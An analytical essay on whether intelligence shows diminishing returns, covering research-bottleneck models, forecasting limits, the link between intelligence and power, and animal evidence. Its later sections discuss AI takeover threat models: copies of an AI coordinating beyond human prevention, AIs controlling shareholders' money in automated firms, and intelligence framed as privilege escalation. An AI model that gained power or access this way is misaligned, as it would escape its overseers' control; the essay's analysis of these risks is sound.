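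One participant in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei concedes too much. The participant argues that AI might put more intellectual labour into a problem than our whole civilization has ever spent on one, so no one can be confident that there is no way round a given bottleneck. That is a fair reply to someone who claims to know that a limit is permanent, but it gives no reason to expect any particular limit to disappear soon.

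Amodei uses the phrase "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" to explain why AI that improves itself may affect the world less than people imagine. But he also expects AI to cure most diseases, so he believes in both diminishing marginal returns and a very large total return.

### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned Amodei's question into a mathematical model. Research in this model consists of many tasks. Machines do some of them and people do the rest, where "machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks so as to make the fastest progress it can. How much it gains from better machines depends on the share of tasks they perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how badly weakness at one task holds back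 the whole. The rate of progress is

k × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where r is the output at each task and k covers everything else, including how far the field has already advanced. The parameter θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks by changing the kind of average. Suppose there are two tasks, each with an output of 1, and one of them improves to 100. If θ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50.5, and the strong task makes up for the weak one. If θ is 0, the result is 10. If θ is −1, it is 1.98, and even infinite output at the strong task could not raise it above 2. Jones assumes that θ is negative.

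When θ is −1, we can think of the tasks as consecutive steps. The time needed for a given amount of progress is the sum of the steps' times, so doing one step instantly saves only the time that step took. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when only part of it speeds up.

Jones then shows that if machines become 1% more productive, progress speeds up by s%, where s is machines' share of research spending. Economists call this ratio of percentages an elasticity, and they can estimate it roughly from laboratories' accounts. Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in American and international figures, so Jones usually takes s to be one third, although much of that third pays for buildings and materials. Machines that are 1% more productive would then speed up progress by a third of 1%.

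The elasticity falls as machines improve, because the laboratory moves its money to the human tasks that are now holding it up. For a large improvement, in which machines become λ times as productive, progress with θ at −1 speeds up by a factor of

(1 − s + s/√λ)^(−2)

With s at one third, this gives the second column below. The third column shows machines' share of spending after the improvement, which is also the new elasticity. The last column shows the slope calculated from the formula, which is the marginal return as defined earlier.

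| Machine productivity | Rate of progress | Machines' share of spending | Extra progress per further unit of productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 14% | 0.023 |
| 100 | 2.04 | 5% | 0.001 |
| Infinite | 2.25 | 0% | 0 |

Infinitely good equipment only slightly more than doubles the rate of progress. At the start, machine tasks take up a third of the time and a third of the money. Making them instant leaves two thirds of the time, so progress is 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend its whole budget on the human tasks, 1.5 times as much as before, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the microscopes and accelerators stay as they are, the limit falls to 1.44.

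These small numbers are for the case where people keep all the tasks they have now. Jones also models AI taking over some of them. The next table starts with machines performing half of all tasks and otherwise uses the same assumptions.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Rate of progress at present productivity | 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.68 | 2.04 | 2.25 |
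| 25% | 1.19 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.04 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Marginal returns diminish along every row, but the total can be 2.25 or 225, so knowing that returns diminish isn't enough to determine the total. If AI took over every human task, marginal returns would not diminish, because progress would rise in proportion to machine productivity.

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. With θ at −1, AI would have to take over about half of human research tasks before a tenfold acceleration became possible, however intelligent it was. To reach that acceleration, machines would need to become about 100 times as productive if AI took over 60% of the tasks, and about ten times as productive if it took over 80%. He expects the biggest accelerations where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, and much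 smaller ones in drug development and particle physics.

Even a small acceleration in growth can eventually raise living standards a great deal. If the 1.44-fold limit applied to the whole economy, productivity growth would rise from 1.8% a year to 2.6%. After 150 years at that rate, living standards would be nearly 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. Jones warns that the economy as a whole may be harder to speed up than one field of research, because the slowest industries will hold back the rest. Ideas may also become harder to find as a field advances, in which case growth would later slow again.

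### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The limits in Jones's tables depend heavily on θ. If people keep all their present tasks, infinitely productive machines speed up progress 2.25-fold when θ is −1, about 3.4-fold when it is −0.5, and 86-fold when it is −0.1. When θ is zero, there is no limit.

Jones relies mainly on a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They looked at how research teams' results varied with their members, and estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ was negative in every field and about −1 in the typical one. This is good evidence that a brilliant researcher can't fully make up for a weak colleague, but weaker evidence about machines, because the study measured differences between people, none of whom was a hundred times as productive as the others.

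He also points to the history of research tools. His computer takes a minute to do a large statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet our understanding of economics hasn't advanced nearly as fast. Jones also thinks that AlphaFold has not by itself sped up drug design very much. These cases do suggest strong bottlenecks. But in each of them a machine took over a narrow set of tasks, as in the top row of the table, so they don't show how much AI will speed up research if it takes over most of the tasks.

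The model also has a fixed list of tasks. In it, a laboratory can spend more money on a slow task or automate it, but it can't invent a method that makes the task unnecessary, which is what Amodei hopes AI will do with animal experiments. Jones's figures are therefore most useful for the years immediately after an improvement in AI.

### Chollet's ball

Chollet's comparison of intelligence to a ball that can only get so round comes from a series of posts in March 2026. He wrote that even smart people are not quite at the maximum, and that humans can get most of the machines' other advantages, such as speed and memory, from tools. (He had made a different argument in 2017, about how much a mind depends on its surroundings.)

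The blogger Alex Towell writes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that when Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, he means how efficiently a system turns experience into an understanding that also works in new situations. Someone who needs only three examples of a puzzle is more intelligent in this sense than someone who needs three thousand.

There is surely some limit to what anyone can learn from three examples. But nobody knows how close people are to it, partly because the standard mathematical model of a perfect learner, Solomonoff induction, can't be computed. Towell adds that being close to the limit on one kind of problem doesn't mean being close on others. Human minds are good at the kinds of problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few allies and rivals, but those problems may not be representative of the ones in science.

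Towell's main objection concerns working memory. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can think about only around seven at once, and so may miss a pattern that involves dozens of them. He gives the example of protein folding, because a protein's shape depends on many parts that all affect each other. Researchers with supercomputers worked on it for decades before AlphaFold. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a tool people built, and that they now have the answers. That seems right, but then "people with tools" includes the machines whose advantage is in question.

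A maximum conversion ratio would also limit only how much a mind can learn from a given amount of experience. If people extract 80% of what there is to learn from a set of data, a perfect learner would get only 1.25 times as much from it. With a hundred times as much data of equal value, it would learn 125 times as much as people do from the original set. Similarly, engineers who have brought a turbine close to its maximum efficiency can still generate more electricity by building another one.

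### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the world, rather than intelligence, limits performance on many important tasks. Some events involve so much chance that even the best possible forecaster will often be wrong. They call this unavoidable error "irreducible error" and think that human performance is already close to the limit in many areas. They consider chess an exception, because human limitations matter so much there that machines could far surpass us. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple tools. Contests between AI and human forecasters can test this prediction.

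Suppose that in each of 100 elections, the favourite has a 70% chance of winning, given everything anyone could know beforehand. The best possible forecaster would pick the favourite every time and be right about 70 times. If a trained person is right 68 times, any amount of extra intelligence would add only about two correct predictions.

However, some apparent ceilings are really bottlenecks in data, because how much error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster can observe. A better poll might raise the 70% figure to 80%, and a smarter forecaster might think of one.

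Even much better data extends forecasts of chaotic systems only modestly. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If we measure the starting conditions ten times as accurately, the forecast stays useful for about 6.6 days longer. This simple case has no absolute limit on how far ahead we can forecast, but each further 6.6 days requires another tenfold improvement in accuracy. This is why Amodei expects even an incredibly powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than we can.

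Limits on prediction don't necessarily limit power. A casino can't predict where the roulette ball will land, but it makes money because it sets the odds. An AI that was no better than a good pollster at predicting an election might still be much better at running a campaign. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting claim is correct, it doesn't settle how much an AI could influence the events it forecasts.

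### Which tasks have headroom?

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, collects objections to the argument that AI threatens human survival. One is that AI can greatly surpass people only at tasks that leave a lot of room to improve on human performance, and nobody knows how much room there is in the areas that matter. Grace guesses that there is a lot.

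Grace sees little room for improvement where people already perform almost perfectly, as at noughts and crosses, or already get most of the available value. If forks are 95% as good as they can be, a perfect fork is only about 5% better than an ordinary one. She also sees little room in some very hard problems, where further improvement quickly becomes impossible for anybody. For example, she suspects that AI won't predict the weather much further ahead than we do.

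There is probably much more headroom in jobs where speed matters and thinking takes up the time, since someone who works twice as fast gets twice as much done. Headroom is also likely where people use clumsy methods, as in mental arithmetic. Grace notices that she seems to use her intuitions about water when she thinks about the economy, and a mind made for thinking about economies could presumably do better. Theory may show that perfect play in some games is far better than any we have seen, and she suggests that chess could be one of them.

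Competition is more complicated. A slightly better chess player or advertiser can take a win or a customer from a rival, which gives the rival a reason to improve too. The value of being a little better than the opponent needn't diminish as both improve, but if they improve equally, neither ends up better off. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence lawyers, with the same verdicts as before. If only one side has the better lawyer, that side may win nearly every case. Total returns to intelligence in a contest can therefore be large for one party even when they are zero for all parties combined.

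*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) offers a general mathematical version of the ceiling argument. It considers a series of ever larger AI systems, each of which can solve every task that the previous one could. The share of tasks they solve can't fall or exceed 100%, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. This is true of any score that has a maximum and never falls, and the gains could still grow for a long time first. The share of tasks solved also doesn't measure their value, since the last 1% that AI learns to solve might include a cure for cancer.

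### Small errors and long plans

Near-perfect accuracy sounds like a ceiling, but improving it can make a big difference when a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out how big. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The longest task it can complete with probability q is then

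n = ln(q)/ln(p)

A plan that must succeed 90% of the time can have about 10 steps if the error rate is 1% per step, and about 105 if it is 0.1%.

Whether the improvement matters depends on the use. An insurer that charges $100 for a policy and pays out $1,000 on a claim breaks even if one customer in ten claims. It can reduce the share of its policies that end in a claim by predicting better which customers will claim and refusing to insure them. The table compares its average profit with the length of a plan.

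| Errors per policy or step | Insurer's profit per policy | Steps in a plan that succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | 1 |
| 1% | $90 | 10 |
| 0.1% | $99 | 105 |
| 0.01% | $99.90 | 1,053 |

With the same improvements in accuracy, the insurer gains $90, then $9, then 90 cents, and can never make more than $100, while the planner's range grows roughly tenfold each time.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested language models without relying on these assumptions. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, yet even the best of them was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. Bigger models stayed accurate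 for much longer, with no clear sign of diminishing returns.

The models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which shortened the tasks they could complete. When Sinha and colleagues filled the record with false answers, accuracy fell further, and making the models bigger didn't help. Models that reason before they answer didn't have this problem. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 tests, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for the runner-up. Adding up numbers is very different from running a company, but the experiment shows that models with almost equal scores on one step can perform very differently over many steps.

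Long plans in the real world can also go wrong for reasons that no planner could foresee. Suppose this happens at each step with a probability of 0.5%. Cutting the planner's own errors from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of steps the planner can manage from 7 to 17, and a planner who never made a mistake would manage only 21. People usually deal with this by checking their progress and changing the plan. A system that can do so may complete much longer projects than the formula allows, and intelligence helps with noticing what has gone wrong.

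### Copies, know-how and patterns too complex to explain

In his 2026 essay on Chollet's posts, Noah Smith begins by asking why most people live much as they did before, even though AI has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years. One possible explanation, which Smith had raised a year earlier, is that individual humans are already near the maximum at a few kinds of thinking. His example was the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but Smith supposes that he would sound like any fairly smart person when recommending a place for lunch, perhaps because nobody can be much better than that at choosing one.

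Smith still expects large gains from AI, partly because the world may contain regularities too complicated for a person to understand or explain, which he calls "cloud laws". For decades, researchers looked for the principles behind human language and made little progress. Language models then learned to write like people without anyone finding those principles. Smith suggests that economies, plasmas and turbulent air may have patterns of the same kind. So far this is mostly speculation, and some of these systems may be chaotic instead. If he is right, there is still a lot that greater intelligence could be used to discover.

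He also thinks AI could collect the know-how that companies never write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee knows how the company does it, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread among many people. Chinese refiners of rare earth metals have built up their methods over four decades. Smith imagines cameras and sensors recording everything in an American refinery, and an AI using the data to suggest a series of small improvements. The refinery would still have to try each suggestion, so the speed of the chemistry would remain a bottleneck, but it might need far fewer trials.

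Smith thinks the most obvious advantage of machines is that we can make more of them. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, whereas a society can use part of its output to build more data centres. He compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel will dramatically increase capability. Smith's argument doesn't depend on such an increase, since a million agents can be useful by doing a million ordinary jobs.

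Copying avoids Chollet's ceiling, but not the bottlenecks in Jones's model. In that model, a machine that costs a tenth as much has the same effect as one that is ten times as productive, so unlimited free copies that did only the tasks machines do now would speed up research just 2.25-fold. To speed it up much more, the copies would have to take over the work that people do, including the physical work, for which Smith expects them to need robots.

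## The view that one mind's intelligence confers little power

Bottlenecks and ceilings limit what a mind gains by becoming smarter than a person. A more radical view is that the total returns to intelligence are small. On this view, even human intelligence gives an individual very little power, and humans are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and cooperate. If this is right, a machine somewhat smarter than the smartest human might still be nearly powerless, whether or not marginal returns diminish.

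### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order furniture, electronics, and drinks from across the oceans. Bob is far more powerful although Alice is cleverer, so his advantage can't come from his own intelligence. Much of it comes from what Alice and everyone after her worked out and passed on. Some comes from coordination, since Bob's society has banks and the internet, while Alice's could manage only an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace leaves open whether coordination is a product of intelligence, because her argument requires only that it isn't a product of Bob's own intelligence.

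She concludes that human-level intelligence alone gets its owner "nearly nothing". Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, had already distinguished intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved considerably. They add that techne varies more between people than intelligence does, and infer that machines would probably take a long time to overtake human techne.

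Unlike Alice, a clever person today has a whole society to draw on. But Grace argues that most of what is good in this person's life comes from technology that everybody shares, and that the person's own work buys only a small share of it. Someone twice as clever as anyone else would get a larger share of the same technology, not technology twice as good, because doubling one person's tiny contribution to it would barely improve it.

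Grace thinks that when people imagine an AI slightly smarter than a person quickly inventing better weapons than ours, they forget that it takes a society to develop such weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. She does find it plausible that the project would have taken twice as many person-years without certain people, probably those who ran it. This is a large concession, because if a handful of people halved the work, together they were worth a hundred thousand others.

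How much one mind can add depends on how people's efforts combine. In digging a canal, efforts add up, so a machine that does the work of ten people adds 0.01% to a workforce of 100,000. In mathematics, success may depend on the best person alone. Grace imagines that several people can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Society as a whole can't solve a 10 either, so the first AI that can has surpassed all of society, even though it is only mildly better than the best human. AI's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture looks like an example. Building an atomic bomb takes both kinds of work, because someone has to have the idea and thousands of people have to separate the uranium.

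### Authority and trust

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reaches a similar view by looking at politics in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He had used the popular definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, Patel argues, then the most powerful people don't have the most of it, since physicists don't run the world.

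Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy give us the wrong intuitions about how much power intelligence confers, because their designers isolated strategic reasoning and rewarded it. In the real world, he argues, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from the American government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. But AI companies are making their models smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and he sees no strong link between skill at such tasks and power. He therefore expects automated firms to beat their rivals through ordinary competition, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everyone.

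The forum essay *Intelligence as privilege escalation* describes much of the power people hold as "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move a fortune because banks accept his signature, but a much cleverer person without that authority can't. The essay defines intelligence as the ability to get access that nobody meant to give you, as a hacker does. It says that a mind far smarter than its rivals might gain enormous power in one jump, but that probably no individual in history has done so, and that such jumps may become harder as people restrict access to more of the world.

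Great intelligence may even make power harder to gain. In a passage reproduced in *Pfeffer on the limitations of intelligence as a path to power*, the management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer observes that exceptionally smart people often think they can do everything themselves, so they don't keep potential allies informed. They can also become arrogant or intimidate others. An AI needn't share these human tendencies, however.

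The usual reply to Patel is that he defines intelligence too narrowly. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that nerds don't run the world, but uses "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice. Charisma and engineering talent both result from processes in the brain, so a machine that could do everything a human brain does would have both. This is a good answer to the point about physicists, but it doesn't answer the point about authority, because an exact copy of Trump's brain running on a computer nobody had heard of would have all his charisma but wouldn't command an army.

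One reader of Patel's essay asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Presumably they couldn't, which would mean that power requires a good deal of intelligence. The most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, but this shows only that other things matter too.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky in 2017

Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argued that a mind's environment limits what its intelligence can achieve. In his view, a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture, and improving the brain alone does little, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't make a whole factory line faster. He wrote that a smart person who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He also thought that an AI with a superhuman brain, in a human body in our world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does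 today. If a better brain were enough to achieve more, he reasoned, people with extremely high IQs would already have extraordinary control over their lives and would be solving the world's major problems.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He objects most often that its arguments would also rule out humans. A chimpanzee's brain is part of a larger system too, yet humans became much more capable than chimpanzees. He also argues that we can't find the limits of possible minds by looking at the cleverest people, because human brains all have nearly the same design, and Einstein's wasn't 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster.

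This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a better brain can't achieve more. It is weaker against Chollet's claim about culture, because chimpanzees also lack most of the culture he considers decisive.

AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a better test of that claim. Human Go players study a vast record of past games and grow up playing against masters. Yudkowsky thinks that even the most talented person would lose to a professional of the lowest rank if he had to reinvent the game's strategy alone. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and became far better than any human in three days of playing against itself. A single system therefore didn't need what civilization had learned about Go. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why scientific reasoning should be different, since humanity also had to teach itself.

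A computer can simulate a Go board perfectly with little computation, so AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in those three days. Someone developing a drug can't simulate patients perfectly, and has to wait for results from real ones. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of a problem before it can solve it, but he objects that Chollet goes from "some" to "so much that it slows everything down" without an argument. The objection is fair, but AlphaGo Zero's success doesn't show how much experience science requires either.

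Yudkowsky also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. He infers that human minds combine inefficiently, because speech carries so little information between brains, and that a single mind therefore doesn't need a thousand times the brainpower to beat a thousand people. But chess is close to the extreme case where only the best player counts, since a thousand people can't divide up the work of finding a move as they can the work of building a ship.

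He accepts that bottlenecks exist. He guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast but still used ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times as fast. The bottleneck would then remove 95% of the improvement, but a 50-fold speedup would still transform the field. Chollet's essay contains no comparable estimate, so we can't tell from it whether the environment removes all of the benefit of a better brain or just a lot of it.

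### Small for whom?

The claim that intelligence confers little power can be about a mind with no society around it, a mind that already has everything society supplies, or a whole population of minds. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

| Claim | Grace | Patel | Chollet (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mind with no society has little power | Yes | Not discussed | Yes |
| Within a society, being much cleverer adds little to one person's power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
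| Intelligence gives a whole population little power | No | No | No, though he doubts that better brains would speed up its progress |

Nobody in the table thinks that intelligence gives a whole population little power. Grace attributes Bob's comforts to the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between their times. Patel tells the story of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel thinks they helped it build a global empire, so Britain gained far more from Trevithick's intelligence than he did.

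The return to raising one person's ability can be far smaller than the return to raising everyone's. Suppose that each of a million people adds one unit to a common stock of goods, which they divide equally. If one person becomes twice as productive, his share rises by a millionth of a unit, whereas if everyone does, each share rises by a whole unit. Someone who studied only exceptional individuals in this society would find almost no benefit from being exceptional, and would miss the benefit of raising everyone's ability, which is a million times as large.

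Chollet comes closest to doubting the power of whole populations. He wrote that civilization, not any individual, would create superhuman AI, and that the rise of "better brains" would change civilization's progress no more than earlier technologies had. The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagreed with the second claim in a December 2017 blog post. He agreed with Chollet that the individuals who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone. But he thought that simulating even average people, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate scientific discovery.

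### Why the credit can't be divided

If Bob's power requires both intelligence and accumulated knowledge, we can't say how much of it is due to each. Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, makes a related point about the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions. Escaping from a lion requires arms and legs as well as a competent head.

Suppose that a person's power is intelligence multiplied by knowledge:

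P = I × K

Suppose power is intelligence (I) times knowledge (K). An average person in the Stone Age has I = 1 and K = 1, and therefore a power of 1. A modern genius has I = 2 and K = 1,000, and therefore a power of 2,000. Without intelligence, the genius would have no power, so intelligence seems to account for all 2,000 units. The same is true of knowledge, so the two contributions add up to twice the power that exists. The genius's power can't be divided into a share due to intelligence and a share due to knowledge, any more than a field's area can be divided between its length and its width.

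We might hope to divide the increase from 1 to 2,000 instead. The trouble is that the result depends on which input we raise first:

| Order | Gain from doubling intelligence | Gain from multiplying knowledge by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence first | 1 | 1,998 |
| Knowledge first | 1,000 | 999 |

Economists sometimes average each factor's contribution over all possible orders of adding the factors, and call the result the Shapley value. Here it is 500.5 units for intelligence and 1,498.5 for knowledge. Averaging may be a fair way to divide a reward, but it doesn't show what produced the power.

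In this model, intelligence multiplied power by 2 and knowledge multiplied it by 1,000, regardless of which came first. But those factors reflect how much each input changed. Likewise, in Grace's comparison, Alice and Bob differ a little in intelligence and enormously in the knowledge available to them, so knowledge is bound to explain most of their difference in power. Intelligence explains most of the difference between Bob and his cat, which lives among the same technology but can use little of it.

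The marginal return to intelligence still has a definite value, even though the credit for the total can't be divided. With knowledge held fixed, the slope is

dP/dI = K

An extra unit of intelligence therefore adds 1 unit of power in the Stone Age and 1,000 today. If the two inputs multiply each other, Alice's hard life is evidence only that intelligence is worth little without a library. The claim that a clever person in a modern society gains only slightly more than her neighbours needs separate support, from comparisons between people who have access to the same knowledge.

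Holding knowledge fixed also leaves out one of the main effects of intelligence, producing more knowledge. If the million people in the earlier example use their doubled ability to make discoveries, K grows faster and their descendants benefit too. Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the automation company Mechanize, told Patel in an interview that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". The comparison is a useful warning against explaining everything by one input, but steam engines were still very valuable, partly because they made other improvements possible.

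### What AI systems could take from society

An AI would not have to start where Alice did. Grace guesses that AI systems would easily do better than humans at extracting information from human knowledge, and at coordinating. If so, she concedes, the argument about AI risk may change little even though human power comes from society rather than from individual minds. AI systems might be in an even better position to compete with us than their individual intelligence suggests.

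She has some doubts about how much AI systems could learn by reading. People pick up habits and customs from each other, and a factory's owner benefits from the thinking of those who built it, even if nobody wrote it down. AI systems could probably learn from such sources too, if people gave them the same opportunities.

AIs could also gain power by being copied in large numbers. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that the biggest advantages of AIs have "nothing to do with raw IQ". A human expert spends decades learning, and most of that knowledge is lost when the expert dies. A company could make as many copies of an AI expert as its computers could run, each with all the original's skills and unwritten know-how. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI chief executive,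 and a central model could absorb what every copy learned. Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly described how such firms would work. Still, the essay shows that he can doubt the power of a single brilliant mind while expecting millions of them to have enormous power.

In a forum reply to Patel's 2026 essay, a reader combined the two ideas. Among humans, the person who understands physics is rarely the one who knows how to lead, so the two have to find and trust each other. An AI could have both abilities, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue a common goal in ways that people could not prevent. This assumes that the copies would share a goal, but copies that worked for rival firms might not, at least if their training made them loyal to their employers.

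Even perfectly united copies, which can supply each other with labour and information, would depend on outsiders for forms of power such as legal rights and voters' trust. Grace points out that AI systems may lack rights, wages and positions of authority, and that people have good reason to distrust machines whose values they don't understand. The AIs will be competing with people who have AI tools, so their advantage may be smaller than a comparison with unaided humans suggests. Grace also thinks the total amount of AI thinking matters. A group of AIs that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but a group as capable as a million human civilizations probably could.

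Grace also asks why a more intelligent agent should win in the long run against someone who starts with more money and allies. Compound growth is one possible reason. Suppose an AI has 1% of a rival's wealth, but its better decisions make its wealth grow by 20% a year while the rival's grows by 5%. The AI overtakes the rival in the 35th year. But if the AI's owners keep everything it earns, its own wealth doesn't grow and it never catches up. Ownership may be a weaker safeguard than this implies, because Patel expects the AIs running an automated firm to know everything about it and the shareholders to know roughly nothing. The AIs would then in practice decide how to spend the shareholders' money.

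## How much of the gap between animals and humans is due to intelligence

The views described so far differ first in how they explain the human lead over other animals. Yudkowsky attributes most of it to better brains, and expects brains better than ours to bring similar gains. Grace attributes most of it to knowledge that people share and accumulate, so she expects much less from a better brain alone.

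Nobody disputes that humans have an enormous lead over other animals. There are more than eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, which survive only where people have not cleared their habitat. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that humans weigh nearly nine times as much as all wild mammals combined, including whales, and that livestock weigh more than humans. Farming takes up more than a third of the world's land.

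### When the gap opened

Most of humans' lead over other animals is recent. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but a commenter in the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that it began farming only about 12,000 years ago, built its earliest known city about 9,000 years ago and developed modern-style writing maybe 5,000 years ago. Humans with brains much like ours therefore lived without farms for about 94% of their history. The population was probably only a few million when farming began and has since grown more than a thousandfold, which is too much growth for better brains to explain. Even the recent genetic changes that Reich found in ancient DNA amount to about one standard deviation, which is an ordinary difference between neighbours.

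The writer David Chapman, quoted by another commenter, goes too far when he concludes that for hundreds of thousands of years humans "were not more powerful than chimpanzees". Before anyone farmed, people had spread from Africa to Siberia, Australia and the Americas, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. People had probably also helped to wipe out many of the largest land animals. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review of the evidence, notes that the extinctions occurred in every climate zone and almost entirely among large land animals. Most current research attributes them at least partly to modern humans, though the question remains controversial.

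Human ancestors may have been powerful even earlier. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro et al., 2020) analysed 279 fossil finds from 88 carnivore species over four million years. As hominin brains grew from less than 500 to about 1,500 cubic centimetres, the extinction rate of large carnivores rose, while that of small ones stayed constant. Hominins could have caused this without hunting, by driving the carnivores away from their kills, perhaps with thorny branches.

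Forests shrank so closely in step with brain growth that it is impossible to tell from the fossils which one caused the carnivores' decline. Faurby and colleagues therefore compared different parts of Africa today, and calculated that past changes in climate and forest would hardly have altered the share of large carnivores. That makes hominins the likelier cause. Still, anything else that increased steadily over those four million years would fit the fossils about as well as brain size does.

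The late start of farming may have had little to do with intelligence. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so the cold, unstable climate before then had probably held it back.

### Do smarter animals usually dominate?

If intelligence generally brought dominance, cleverer animals should tend to dominate less clever ones, though to a lesser degree than humans do. Grace looks for this pattern in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* and doesn't find it. Chimpanzees are cleverer than lions and leopards, but don't control either and are sometimes killed by them. Grace also observes that elephants don't rule gnats, and don't obviously have more control over the environment than gnats do.

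But elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, so elephants could gain little by outcompeting gnats. Biologists have made fairer comparisons by asking whether bigger-brained species do better at the same challenge. *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) examined more than 440 releases of mammals, from 66 species, outside their native range. About 77% of the releases produced a lasting population. Species with large brains for their body size succeeded more often, although absolute brain size made no difference.

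We estimate that doubling a species' brain size without changing its body size multiplies its odds of success by about 1.8 if the paper's logarithms are base ten, or 3.8 if they are natural. This estimate uses the model that also accounts for the number of animals released and the variety of habitats a species can use. A species with a 77% chance of success would then have a chance of 86% or 93%. That is a useful advantage, but the number of animals released predicted success even more reliably.

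*Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) found the same pattern among reptiles and amphibians in six of seven regions of the world, with Australasia as the exception. Other evidence gives less support to the idea that larger brains help. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* found that, among 121 bird families, those with larger brains were no more likely to colonize remote islands on their own. Pigeons and rails colonized them as successfully as crows and parrots did, and island birds mostly evolved their larger brains after they arrived. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no sign that larger brains help parrot species become established in the United States, though the paper describes its model as cursory.

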